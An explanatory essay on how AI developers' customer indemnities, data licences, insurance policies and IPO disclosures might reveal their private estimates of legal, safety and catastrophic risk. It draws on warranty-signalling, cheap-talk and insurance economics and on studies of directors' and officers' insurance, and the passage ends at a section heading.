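# What AI developers' indemnities, licensing deals and insurance reveal about their private risk estimates

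## What the contracts are and why outsiders read them

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train and sell advanced general-purpose models, sign contracts that settle in advance who pays if something goes wrong. They promise to defend business customers against certain lawsuits, pay publishers for the use of text and images, and buy insurance. Each contract commits money based on some view of what might happen, so some outsiders read the terms for clues to a developer's private risk estimate, which is the probability and size of a loss that its decision-makers believe in, whatever they say in public.

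AI developers can say alarming things in public. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Yet Anthropic sells its Claude models to businesses on terms familiar to any software buyer. In November 2026 it raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history (CBS News, *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history*, 2026). A few weeks before the company published its offering documents, a Semafor columnist wondered how the lawyers would describe that sort of risk to shareholders and wrote a satirical version (*How do you price the end of the world?*, 2026).

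One might expect a company that took such odds seriously to stop selling or to write very unusual contracts. Perhaps the executives don't mean the figures, or perhaps they do but ordinary commercial contracts aren't suited to an event of that kind. In the second case, the contracts may still be good evidence about smaller, nearer losses.

### The three contracts

An indemnity is a promise to pay another party's legal costs and damages if someone brings a specified kind of claim against that party. Suppose an advertising agency uses a model to write copy, and a novelist sues the agency because a passage closely resembles one of the novelist's books. If the model's developer has indemnified the agency against such claims, the developer pays for the agency's lawyers and any damages. The developer pays nothing until someone makes a claim. Steve Charkoudian and Omer Tene, partners at the law firm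 Goodwin, surveyed these terms for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, about two years after ChatGPT's launch. By then Microsoft, Google and OpenAI all offered paying customers an indemnity, chiefly against claims over intellectual property such as copyright.

A carve-out is a condition under which the developer's indemnity does not apply, such as when the customer has not followed the product instructions. Some indemnities also require the customer to pay the developer if the customer's use of the model leads to a claim.

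A liability cap limits how much one party can recover from the other. It matters most when the customer itself has a claim against the developer, for example because the model corrupted a database. The cap also limits payments under the indemnity unless the contract exempts them. According to the IAPP survey, developers typically start negotiations by refusing or capping liability for indirect losses, such as the customer's missed sales, while leaving the customer's own liability unlimited. A low cap can leave the customer with most of a loss. *The AI Indemnification Gap* (2026), a tianpan.co blog post for software engineers, gives the example of a $1 million cap and a $50 million claim, where the customer bears 98% of the loss.

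A data licence is a paid permission to use someone's text, images, music or other material. The developer pays the publisher on an agreed schedule, whether or not anything goes wrong. In return, the publisher gives up the right to sue over the uses the licence permits, so part of the fee pays for avoiding a lawsuit. The rest may pay for benefits unrelated to legal risk, such as clean files, access to a paywalled archive or future news articles. An outsider who learns the total fee still has to guess how much of it pays for each.

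A developer that buys insurance pays a premium, usually every year, and in return the insurer takes on a risk and pays claims up to the policy limit. An exclusion is a clause that removes a kind of loss from the policy. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, found AI exclusions spreading through two standard business policies: commercial general liability, for injury or damage to outsiders, and errors and omissions, for professional mistakes. A company can also self-insure, keeping the risk and setting aside its own money for losses. Some AI companies have considered this, according to EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026), which also cites a report that OpenAI could not buy as much cover as its lawsuits might require.

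The developer and its insurer must agree on a premium, so it depends on both companies' beliefs about risk. This makes it harder to infer the developer's own estimate from the premium.

### Three kinds of risk

Much of the confusion about what contracts can show comes from using one word, "risk", for very different losses.

Legal risk is the chance of losing money to lawsuits or regulators. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit, the largest copyright settlement in history. As EconoFact notes, the deal did not resolve the underlying legal issue, so other developers still face it.

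Safety risk is the chance that a model harms users or other people on a scale that courts can handle and companies can pay for. Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after a series of exchanges with ChatGPT about his mental health. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that it had designed the product to foster psychological dependency. A suit like theirs turns a safety harm into a legal cost. If nobody sues and no regulator steps in, the same harm may cost the developer nothing, and its contracts would not reflect it.

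Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm so large that neither the developer nor its insurers could pay for it, up to and including human extinction. A pandemic that someone engineered with a model's help could be an example. It differs from safety risk in the size of the loss, so a cyberattack might count as either. Levine (2025), in *AI Insurance Is Expensive*, points out that after extinction there would be no humans left to sue. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, calls this an extreme judgment-proof problem. A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages it might owe, and so has no financial reason to care about losses above its assets. A company with $1 trillion in assets would lose the same amount in a $2 trillion disaster as in a $20 trillion one.

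The three contracts reach these risks very unevenly.

| Contract | Legal risk | Safety risk | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indemnity to a customer | Yes, mainly copyright and similar claims | Seldom | No |
| Data licence | Yes, claims by that publisher | No | No |
| Insurance policy | Yes, unless an exclusion applies | Yes, unless an exclusion applies | Only up to the policy limit |

Legal and safety losses at least have a short track record. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, reported on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which businesses that merely use AI, the ones indemnities protect, barely appear. If few of them have been sued, indemnities have probably cost developers little, and a generous one may reflect the small number of lawsuits so far more than confidence about the future.

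Most arrangements for covering catastrophic AI risk are still proposals. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes a catastrophe bond, in which investors put up money as collateral against a defined AI disaster and the developer pays them a regular coupon that works like an insurance premium. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls on Congress to prepare a federal backstop for losses too large for private insurers. Trout proposes requiring developers to buy an indemnity from the government, for a fee that rises with the risk. A traded bond would give outsiders a market price for the risk of an AI catastrophe, which none of the three existing contracts provides.

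### What outsiders can see

Developers publish their standard terms, so anyone can read the indemnity, its carve-outs and the cap. They sell on several tiers, with off-the-shelf agreements for small users, enterprise versions for larger ones and negotiated deals for the very largest, and they generally give more protection for a higher price, according to IAPP. The public terms therefore show what a customer gets without bargaining. The concessions developers will make to big customers would be more interesting, but those stay in private agreements.

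Data licences and insurance policies are mostly private. The public learns their prices when someone leaks them to reporters or the other party announces the deal. Leaked prices often come without the deal's conditions, which makes them hard to interpret. Court papers are more dependable, because a judge has to approve a class-action settlement and the amount goes on the record, but they cover only disputes that reached court.

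Outsiders also read securities filings. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement, which includes a prospectus listing the risk factors that securities law requires it to disclose to investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, is the most informative document of this kind for an AI developer. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, found in it uncapped indemnities, rising costs for insuring directors and officers, and an admission that insurance had not fully paid for the copyright settlement. Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, noted Anthropic's warning in the filing that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents. That warning includes no premium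 or policy limit that an outsider could use.

Every company that goes public has to disclose its risks (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*), and the disclosure is meant for shareholders. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic wrote little about the risks to everybody else. Harm to other people that never costs the company money has no obvious place in such a disclosure.

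Outsiders have no such document for OpenAI. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026) reports that the company filed confidentially, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that it has since delayed its listing. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that the regulator requires a company to publish its registration statement, along with every confidential draft, at least 15 days before its investor roadshow begins. Until OpenAI does so, an apparent difference between the two companies may reflect what each has had to disclose.

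Outsiders can sometimes learn about a developer's contracts from the other party's filings. The newsletter writer capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, traced Anthropic's purchases of computing power through its suppliers' filings. SpaceX listed a cloud agreement worth $1.25 billion a month in its prospectus, while Google and Amazon, whose deals with Anthropic are larger, included them in company-wide totals. Disclosure of data licences could easily vary in the same way, because a fee that a small publisher must explain to its shareholders is negligible for a conglomerate.

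The Intercept's *AI giants work hand in hand with the Pentagon, contracts reveal* describes government contracts under which AI companies were to supply the US military with "risk forecasting" about their own future products. This suggests that developers have risk estimates of some kind, or at least were prepared to sell them. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the labs' claim to be skilled at such forecasting was dubious. If Khlaaf is right, people who study the contracts may be looking for an estimate that nobody inside the company ever worked out properly.

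### Two ways to read a contract

Outsiders read contracts because public statements are weak evidence of what developers believe about risk. Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing to make it and isn't bound by it. An executive who warns of extinction may win attention, and one who offers reassurance may win customers, but neither owes anyone money if the forecast is wrong. Statements also change over time. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025) tracks changes since 2015 in the public remarks of OpenAI's Sam Altman on extreme risk. By contrast, a developer that signs an uncapped indemnity and misjudges the risk has to pay. Developers also know things that outsiders don't, such as what went into the training data and how unreleased models behave in tests, and signing a contract gives them a financial reason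 to use that knowledge.

Insurers should strengthen this case because they price risk for a living, but whether they price AI risk well is disputed. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff have argued that liability insurers are unlikely to price AI safety risk in ways that push companies to reduce it. A reply on the blog of LawAI, a legal research institute, finds considerable room for insurers to reduce harm, but only if many conditions are met. The dispute matters here because a premium can't show which developers are careful if careless ones pay the same rate.

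Sceptics doubt that contract terms reveal much about a developer's beliefs, because the terms also depend on what the law requires, what rivals offer, and who needs the deal more. Anthropic's early terms, for example, required businesses that connected their software to its models to indemnify Anthropic against essentially any claim related to that access, even if the business had broken no rule. The Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing* adds that small firms probably lacked the power to change such clauses. By October 2026 Anthropic was disclosing uncapped indemnities of its own in its prospectus. It seems more likely that business customers had started to demand protection and competitors were offering it than that Anthropic, which had agreed to the largest copyright settlement in history, had become much more relaxed about being sued.

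Companies can also tighten their terms for reasons other than a changed opinion of their own product. A company that loses its insurance, for example, has good reason to promise less. *Contracts Covering Risk As Insurance Retreats from AI Exposure* (Mack, 2026) describes indemnities shrinking as insurers pulled back from AI.

The sceptics' argument is strongest for standard terms, which a small customer cannot negotiate. It is somewhat weaker when both sides can walk away, as a large publisher or an insurer can, because a developer that pays a high price has then chosen to pay it. Even in those deals, beliefs about risk are only one influence on the price. A cleaner test would compare two developers that face the same courts and compete for the same customers but offer different terms.

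## How a contract term can reveal a probability

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to indemnify its business customers against copyright claims. The promise brings in extra profit, because some customers won't sign without it, but it also has an expected cost equal to the probability of a claim multiplied by what the claim would cost. A developer that cares only about its average profit will make the promise when the extra profit is larger than the expected cost.

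### The break-even probability

The developer makes the promise when the extra profit, B, is greater than p × L, where p is the developer's own probability of a claim and L is the cost of the claim. An outsider who sees the offer and somehow knows B and L can therefore conclude that p is less than B/L.

Suppose a developer has sales of $1 billion a year, and an indemnity would raise them by 2%, or $20 million. Half of that is profit, so B is $10 million. If a claim would cost $500 million, the break-even probability is 2% a year. A developer that believes p is 0.1% expects to pay out $500,000 a year, for a net gain of $9.5 million. A developer that believes p is 1.5% expects to pay out $7.5 million, for a net gain of $2.5 million. Both would sign the same indemnity, although the second thinks a claim is fifteen times as likely. A refusal is equally imprecise, because it shows only that the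 developer believes p is above 2%, which could mean 3% or 60%.

Outsiders don't usually know B or L either, and the bound moves a long way with both.

| Extra profit from the promise (B) | Cost of a claim (L) | An offer implies p below |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $500 million | 2% |
| $10 million | $50 million | 20% |
| $10 million | $5 billion | 0.2% |
| $100 million | $500 million | 20% |

Both L and B are hard to guess. L depends on whether a copyright claim comes from one novelist or a class of many thousands, and B depends on what rivals do. In the last row of the table, every rival already offers an indemnity, and a developer that refused would lose a fifth of its sales. Such a developer could think there was a 19% chance of a half-billion-dollar claim and still make the promise, which illustrates the sceptics' point about competition.

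Even an outsider who knew B exactly couldn't separate p from L, because the calculation uses only their product. A 10% chance of paying $50 million has the same expected cost as a 1% chance of paying $500 million or a 0.1% chance of paying $5 billion. At best, the offer in the example shows that the developer expects to pay out less than $10 million a year on average. It can't show whether the developer expects frequent small claims or a rare enormous one, a distinction that matters for assessing severe risks. A liability cap helps a little, since it fixes the largest possible payment. But a cap of $100 million also raises the break-even probability to 10%, so the outsider can be more certain of the upper limit on p, but that limit rules out fewer values.

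Several decisions by the same developer would give a better estimate than one, because they can set both a lower and an upper limit on p. Suppose a large customer asks a developer to raise its cap from $100 million to $500 million, and the developer turns down an extra $4 million for this but accepts $8 million. If any claim would be big enough to reach the higher cap, the developer has taken on $400 million of extra exposure, and its p must lie between 1% and 2%. Developers negotiate these terms in private, so outsiders don't see which offers they turn down or accept.

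The inequality reverses when a developer pays to remove a risk. Suppose a developer pays a publisher $20 million for a data licence, and the files are worth $15 million to it. The other $5 million buys freedom from a lawsuit. If the lawsuit would cost $500 million, the developer must think it at least 1% likely. If the files are worth the full $20 million, the fee gives no information about p. Similarly, paying $8 million for $500 million of insurance cover is worth the price on average only if the company thinks a total loss is at least 1.6% likely. Insurers call this ratio of premium to cover the rate on line.

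The ceiling from a developer's indemnity and the floor from its licences can be combined to bound its estimate only if both contracts concern the same risk. An indemnity usually covers claims against customers, while a licence mostly prevents a claim against the developer itself.

### When a promise separates safe sellers from risky ones

Economists have studied this problem in product warranties. The buyer of a washing machine can't see how reliable it is but can see what the guarantee covers. In a model that Michael Spence published in 1977, high-quality firms offer larger warranties than low-quality firms, so buyers can judge quality from the warranty. According to *Warranties* (Wehrt 1998), a survey of this literature, buyers can believe the promise because courts enforce warranties and a firm with more defective products must expect to pay out more. A warranty is therefore a costly signal,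 an act that would cost a high-risk company more than a low-risk one.

In the earlier example, an indemnity gains the developer $10 million but exposes it to a $500 million claim. A careful developer with a 0.2% chance of a claim would pay $1 million on average, so it offers the indemnity. A careless developer with a 3% chance would pay $15 million on average, for a net loss of $5 million, so it doesn't. Customers can then tell the two apart, because the break-even probability of 2% falls between the developers' estimates. If the careless developer's chance of a claim were 1.5%, it would offer the indemnity too, and customers would learn nothing from it.

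In the competitive market that Wehrt describes, low-quality firms copy their rivals' warranties. The firms then compete on price, and the safer one wins only if it saves more on claims than it spends on quality. With the figures above, the careful developer saves $14 million a year on expected claims. It can undercut the careless developer if avoiding legally doubtful training data costs $12 million a year, but if this costs $20 million, the careless developer can charge less while offering the same indemnity.

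Wehrt also notes an exception for firms that dissolve before the defects come to light. A developer that would be unable to pay by the time a claim arrived can promise almost anything, so its promise reveals little about its risk estimate.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, reached a very different result from Spence's. In Grossman's model, a single seller knows the quality of a product, and the buyers have never dealt with that seller before. The seller gives a full warranty whatever the quality, because buyers would take anything less as a sign that the product is poor.

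For example, a machine might be worth $100 to a buyer if it works and $40 if it breaks, so a full warranty would pay $60. With that warranty, the buyer gets $100 of value either way and will pay up to $100 regardless of how reliable the machine is. At that price, a seller earns an average of $97 after warranty payments if 5% of its machines break, but only $82 if 30% do.

Suppose a seller offers the machine for $90 with no warranty. Only an unreliable seller would gain from this, because it earns $82 when it gives the warranty, while a reliable seller earns $97. The buyer therefore concludes that the machine is a bad one, worth only $82 on average, and refuses the offer. So both types of seller give the full warranty, and, as Grossman points out, nobody can infer the machine's quality from the contract.

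The two models disagree partly because they describe different markets. According to Grossman, Spence's result requires many competing sellers and buyers who know from experience how warranties relate to quality. The market for advanced AI models doesn't meet either condition very well, since a few large developers dominate and customers have little claims history to go on. Grossman's assumption of a single seller doesn't fit either. Wehrt cites work by Gal-Or showing that several outcomes are possible in markets with a few large firms, which limits what buyers can learn from a warranty.

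Microsoft, Google and OpenAI all came to offer paying customers an indemnity, which looks more like Grossman's outcome than Spence's. If so, outsiders should pay more attention to any developer that refuses to offer one than to those that do.

A developer may refuse to offer an indemnity because customers won't pay enough for it. Wehrt reports Spence's result that competitive firms offer no warranties when buyers are indifferent to risk and systematically underestimate how often products fail. Suppose customers think a $500 million claim has a 0.1% chance of happening, and the developer thinks 1%. Customers will pay about $500,000 for the indemnity, but the developer needs at least $5 million, so there is no deal. The missing indemnity shows only that the developer thinks a claim is more likely than its customers do, though an outsider might take it as a sign of alarm inside the company.

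Exclusions need similar care. Warranties often lapse if the buyer opens the casing, while parts deep inside the machine, which the buyer can't reach, may be covered for longer. According to Wehrt, sellers limit their promises where the buyer's behaviour affects the chance of failure. Users of AI models strongly affect the chance of a claim. Someone who asks an image generator for a famous cartoon character is much more likely to provoke one than someone who asks for a bowl of fruit. An exclusion for deliberate infringement may therefore reflect worry about customers more than about the model.

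How much a warranty reveals about quality also depends on whether buyers claim. In *Warranties as Signals of Product Quality*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Golding (1982) added buyers who never return a defective product to a standard warranty model. A firm that sold only to these buyers would pay nothing for its failures and would let quality collapse. The buyers foresee this and buy the same products as people who do claim, so the two groups cannot be completely separated. Golding found that many combinations of warranty and quality could then persist.

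The cost of an indemnity depends on how many customers will use it. If half the customers with a valid claim never invoke the indemnity, its expected cost halves and the break-even probability in the main example rises from 2% to 4%. Golding also showed that firms have no incentive to minimise the trouble of claiming. An indemnity with generous headline terms but an awkward claims procedure may therefore cost the firm much less than it appears to.

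### When the developer is buying protection

A developer that promises to pay other people's losses wants customers to think it is safe. When it buys insurance, it is instead asking someone else to pay its own losses, and it may be doing so because it knows it is unsafe. Economists use the term "adverse selection" for the tendency of those who know they are risky to seek more insurance.

Suppose an insurer covers ten developers and can't tell which are risky. Five expect losses of $2 million a year and five expect $10 million. The insurer charges each the average, $6 million. That is three times what the safer developers expect to lose, so they leave. The remaining five expect to lose $10 million each, so the insurer has to raise the premium to at least that. Only the risky developers are still insured, and anyone who knew this would take a large policy as a sign of high risk.

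The process depends on developers knowing more than insurers do. Flo and Rudolf, two founders who spent a month exploring an AI insurance start-up, thought that the largest AI developers had a big information advantage over insurers. They also concluded that these companies would be poor customers, because they are big enough to absorb most losses themselves. A developer that buys little cover may therefore be confident about its models, or it may just be able to bear the losses.

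Evidence from other insurance markets also suggests caution in the opposite direction. *Private Information and its Effect on Market Equilibrium*, by Finkelstein and McGarry, studied American insurance for long-term care, such as a stay in a nursing home. It found that people had private information about their own risk, and that those who knew they were high-risk were more likely to buy. But more cautious people were also more likely to buy, and they were less likely to enter a nursing home. A later version of the research, *Multiple Dimensions of Private Information*, reports that the two groups offset each other, so people with more insurance were not higher-risk overall.

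An outsider who counted policies in that market would have seen no sign of private information, although there was plenty. The same could easily happen with AI developers. A company might buy a large policy because its test results are alarming or because its board is nervous, and these are nearly opposite reasons.

### What cheap talk can still convey

If contracts are this hard to interpret, developers' statements may be worth reconsidering as evidence. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that a statement can be informative even when lying carries no direct penalty. In their example, an employer has an easy job and a hard one, and an applicant, Sally, knows her own ability. If she would be bored in the easy job with high ability and overwhelmed in the hard job with low ability, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can ask her. If she wants the hard job whatever her ability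 because it pays better, her claim to be able tells the employer nothing.

A developer can be in both situations with a single customer. When it warns that a model is unreliable at arithmetic, both benefit if the customer listens. But when it says that its model is safer than a rival's, it wants to be believed whether or not the claim is true.

Most cases fall in between. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) analysed a speaker whose interests partly match the listener's, and showed that the speaker will reveal only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The closer the two sides' interests, the more informative the talk can be. *Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024) sets out a simple version of the mathematics, which is easy to adapt to a developer talking to government officials.

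Suppose the developer knows the danger of its next model on a scale from 0 to 100, and officials initially think every value is equally likely. The developer would like them to believe a figure 10 points below the truth, because it wants lighter rules, but not so light that an accident ruins the industry. If officials believed any exact figure they were given, a developer whose model was at 80 would report 70. Officials would learn to add 10, the developer would subtract another 10, and soon officials would learn nothing from exact figures.

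Vaguer statements can still be credible. Suppose the developer says only "low" or "high", and everyone understands "low" to mean below 70. Officials assume 35, the middle of that range, when they hear "low", and 85 when they hear "high". A developer whose true figure is 80 would like them to believe 70. Saying "high" misses this by 15 points and saying "low" misses it by 35, so the developer honestly says "high", because lying would lower the officials' estimate by more than it wants. If the developer wanted officials to underestimate its figure by 25 points or more, even a two-word vocabulary would break down.

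Whether an outsider should believe cheap talk depends on how closely what the speaker wants the audience to do matches what the audience would want if it knew the truth. Wolitzky notes that every cheap-talk game also has a "babbling" outcome, in which the messages carry no information and the listener ignores them. Farrell and Rabin regard this outcome as absurd when people share a language and have no reason to deceive each other.

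Statements also vary in how strongly the speaker is deterred from lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk, where nothing deters lying, as one extreme of a continuum. At the other extreme are statements that anyone can verify, where a speaker can keep quiet but can't lie. A podcast interview is close to cheap talk. A prospectus is some way from it, since investors can sue over false statements.

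When a seller's claims can be verified, buyers can also learn from what the seller doesn't say. Grossman imagines a seller of boxed apples who is not allowed to lie about the number inside. If the seller says "at least six", buyers should assume there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller says nothing, buyers should assume the box is empty.

Grossman doubted that the legal duty to disclose risks would work as well. Investors can sue over a risk that a company left out, so companies list so many that the important ones are hard to find. A long list of warnings in a prospectus may therefore be the result of careful lawyers rather than a sign of an unusually dangerous company.

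### How far one term should move a belief

Few terms prove anything about a firm's risk. How much a term should change an outsider's estimate of that risk depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how often low-risk firms offer the term divided by how often high-risk firms do. If both groups offer it equally often, the ratio is 1 and the term should not change the estimate.

*Bayes Factors* (Kass and Raftery, 1995) gives the rule for updating a probability expressed as odds, where 50% is 1 to 1. The odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the Bayes factor, which is the ratio of the evidence's probability under one hypothesis to its probability under the other.

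Suppose 90% of low-risk developers offer an uncapped indemnity and 70% of high-risk developers do. The likelihood ratio is 90/70, or about 1.29. An outsider who thought a developer was 50% likely to be low-risk should, after seeing it offer the indemnity, raise that to 56% (odds of 9 to 7). Someone who started at 10% should move only to 12.5%. By a common rule of thumb, evidence with a ratio below 3 is barely worth mentioning.

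A refusal would be stronger evidence in this example, where most developers offer the term. Only 10% of low-risk developers refuse, against 30% of high-risk ones, so the ratio is one third and a refusal would lower an outsider's belief that a developer is low-risk from 50% to 25%. The term would also be much more informative if high-risk developers found it hard to offer. If only 10% of them offered it, seeing it would raise the same belief from 50% to 90%.

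Three independent terms, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.29, would together raise a 50% belief to about 68%. But if a developer took all three from a single template, they reflect one decision, and an outsider who counts them separately will be overconfident.

These percentages are invented, and real ones would be hard to measure because there are only a handful of large developers. An outsider using the method has to guess them, which mostly means guessing how often a risky company would have offered the same term for some other reason.

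### Other reasons for the same term

Copying a standard form may be the most common of these reasons. A small developer's lawyer might take the indemnity from a larger competitor's website, change the company name and publish it. At best, the clause then reflects what the larger company thought about its own products, possibly years earlier.

Even a clause that a company drafts for itself may not reflect the views of the people whose views matter. A chief executive might worry about what the next model could do, while the legal department caps liability at twelve months of fees because software companies usually do. Both may be acting sensibly, but the cap reflects a lawyer's view of ordinary commercial disputes, not the chief executive's view of the model. Because people in a company can hold different estimates, an outsider who refers to the company's estimate has to decide whose estimate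 to use.

The B/L calculation fails when developers are risk-averse, because it assumes they care only about averages. Suppose two developers both put the chance of the $500 million claim at 1%, and each would gain $5 million on average from offering the indemnity. A developer with $100 billion in the bank would readily offer it. One with $600 million might refuse, since paying the claim would leave it with only $100 million. An outsider who compared their terms would wrongly conclude that the smaller company had the more dangerous product. A cautious company will also pay well above its expected losses for insurance, so the premium it accepts can overstate its own estimate of the risk. Some companies buy cover without weighing the risk at all. Flo and Rudolf found that at least one of the AI firms they spoke to needed a policy mainly as a contractual formality.

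Hidden side terms change who bears the loss. Suppose a developer publishes an uncapped indemnity, but its cloud provider has privately agreed to reimburse 80% of any claim. The customer will still get its money, but the developer's own loss is $100 million instead of $500 million, so its break-even probability is 10% instead of 2%. An outsider who sees only the public indemnity would calculate 2%.

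The last obstacle would get worse if this kind of analysis became popular. Once investors and journalists treat a generous indemnity as a sign of safety, a developer gains a reason to offer one for the publicity. If that publicity is worth $30 million to the developer in the main example, B rises from $10 million to $40 million, and the offer now implies only that p is below 8%. A developer might also delete an exclusion for mass-casualty events from its public terms because a reporter could quote it, and rely on a cap elsewhere in the contract to limit its liability to a similar degree.

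## How well contracts have predicted risk in other industries

Economists have inferred risk from contracts in markets where they could later check the outcomes. The closest case to AI developers is directors' and officers' insurance, which pays when shareholders or others sue a company's managers over how they ran it. Researchers have also compared warranties with product reliability, and insurance policies with policyholders' accidents. Insurers' prices have predicted later problems reasonably well. Warranties and the amount of cover that buyers choose have predicted them less consistently.

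### Insurance for directors and officers

When a company first sells shares to the public, its managers know far more about it than investors do. If they know the shares are overpriced, they can expect investors to sue once the price falls, which gives them a reason to buy more insurance. *Managerial Opportunism?* (Chalmers, Dann and Harford, 2002) tested this with confidential insurance records for 72 firms that listed between 1992 and 1996. Shares in the firms that had bought more cover performed significantly worse over the next three years. Someone who had seen the policies could apparently have learned something the managers knew and investors didn't.

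But insurance can also make managers less careful. Acquiring companies whose executives had more cover tended to pay more for their targets, and their share prices did worse when they announced the deal. If something similar happened at the newly listed firms, the cover helped cause the poor performance, and its size is weak evidence of what the managers believed when they bought it.

Canadian evidence is less favourable to the idea. *Is the Demand for Corporate Insurance a Habit?* found no sign of opportunism among Canadian companies. The best predictor of whether a company bought cover, and how much, was what it had done the year before. Its finances and governance seemed to make no difference. If most companies renew last year's policy, the amount of cover mostly reflects a decision from years ago. Researchers disagree about whether companies buy cover opportunistically, according to *Probability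 Updating and the Market for Directors’ and Officers’ Insurance*.

Research on prices has been more encouraging. Much of it uses Canadian companies because Canada made them disclose the details of this insurance and American regulators did not. Core (2000), in *The Directors' and Officers' Insurance Premium*, had usable premiums for 110 of 246 companies. Most of the others had no such insurance or got it through a parent company. Core compared the premiums with nine measures of how tightly shareholders could control the managers, such as the share of outside directors who had joined since the chief executive did, and adjusted for six measures of ordinary business risk, including company size and past lawsuits.

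All nine governance measures had the effect Core expected, and five were statistically significant. A company whose governance was one standard deviation weaker than average, which usually means worse than about five companies in six, paid roughly 32% more than an otherwise similar company. Part of the difference was due to weakly governed companies buying higher limits. For the same limit, they paid about 23% more.

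Core then compared the premiums with chief executives' pay. The part of the premium that business risk and the policy limit didn't explain was higher at companies that paid their chief executives more than their size and performance would justify. This makes it more likely that the insurers had noticed real weaknesses. Core did not test whether companies with high premiums later faced more lawsuits.

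*Insurer Information, Insiders and Initial Public Offering* (Boyer, 2012) came closer to testing a forecast. Boyer had usable records for 180 Canadian companies that went public between 1995 and 2006. Of these, 126 had bought insurance, and 103 disclosed enough to calculate the rate on line, which is the premium divided by the policy limit. The average rate was C$7.23 per C$1,000 of cover, and the highest was almost 40 times the lowest.

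*D&O insurance and IPO performance* (Boyer and Stern, 2014) found that companies that paid a higher rate for directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance had lower returns and more volatile share prices in their first year on the market. The link held when Boyer and Stern adjusted for factors such as size, debt and board independence, and for the possibility that insured companies differed from uninsured ones. They concluded that insurers have information that would be valuable to outside investors.

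Investors usually got that information late. The insurer set its price before the listing, but most companies disclosed it only after their first annual report, when much of the year the price predicted might already be over. Boyer found that the rate did not predict returns in the second year, presumably because investors had by then learned what the insurers knew. An outsider who waits for a contract to become public may learn only what the share price already reflects. Boyer also warned against applying the results to large American companies, since the sample consisted of small Canadian ones.

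According to Core, insurers learned a lot about a company through a long written application, background checks on managers and sometimes interviews. A company that withheld relevant facts risked having its claim refused. Boyer reports that Baker and Griffith, who interviewed 41 people in the trade, found that insurers also tried to judge a company's internal controls and its managers' attitude to risk. Core therefore assumed that the company and its insurer held similar beliefs about the chance of a lawsuit, in which case the premium reflects both. This assumption is harder to make for AI if, as Flo and Rudolf thought, the largest developers know much more than insurers do.

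The rate on line, which is the premium divided by the policy limit, works better for comparing companies' risks than for measuring one company's risk. Boyer treats the premium as the chance of a claim, multiplied by the size of the claim and by the insurer's mark-up for costs and profit. If a claim would use up the whole policy, the rate on line is the chance of a claim multiplied by the mark-up. At a rate of 0.72%, the insurer thinks the chance of a claim each year is 0.48% if the mark-up is 1.5, and 0.24% if the mark-up is 3. But if every company faces the same mark-up, the insurer thinks one that pays twice the rate is twice as likely to make a claim, whatever the mark-up is. An outsider who learned only one AI developer's premium couldn't make this comparison.

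### Warranties and reliability

Warranties should be easier to test, because anyone can read the terms in a shop and thousands of owners soon learn how reliable the product is.

In 1981 the law professor George Priest found no support for the theory that warranties accurately signal a product's reliability. He proposed an "investment theory" instead, in which a warranty assigns each loss to whichever side can prevent it or insure against it more cheaply. For example, a freezer warranty might cover the motor, because the manufacturer can easily fit a better one, but exclude spoiled food, because the owner can easily notice that the freezer has stopped and move the food. Two manufacturers whose motors fail at very different rates could both offer these terms.

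On this theory, a developer might cover copyright claims about its training data, because only the developer chose that data, and exclude claims that customers provoke with their own prompts. It could divide the losses this way whether it thought the chance of a claim was 1% or 10%. One critic objected that Priest had failed to consider many competing explanations for what warranties contain. But if prevention costs have even a moderate influence on the terms, a difference between two companies' terms may have nothing to do with risk.

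Other researchers compared warranties with reliability ratings in the American magazine *Consumer Reports*. Wiener (1985), in *Are Warranties Accurate Signals of Product Reliability?*, found that the two were related for several kinds of consumer goods, as did Kelly (1988). But two earlier studies by Bryant and Gerner, like Priest's, did not support the signalling theory. A better warranty is therefore sometimes evidence of a better product, but a shopper who relied on warranties alone would often be misled.

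Wiener could check the warranties only because the magazine had an independent measure of how often products broke. Hardly any such measure exists for AI indemnities, because the businesses they protect barely appear in lawsuit records so far. Nobody can yet say whether customers of developers with generous indemnities get sued less.

Selling through independent retailers can also make warranty length a weaker signal of reliability. *Crossed signals*, a field study of appliance and electronics sales at a major retailer, concluded that independent retailers are likely to promote brands with shorter warranties. The retailer wants to sell its own extended service contracts, which are more useful to customers whose warranties will soon run out. A manufacturer with very reliable goods may then gain little from a long warranty. In the break-even calculation, B is small, so the manufacturer may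 offer a short warranty even though p is also small.

### Whether riskier buyers choose more insurance

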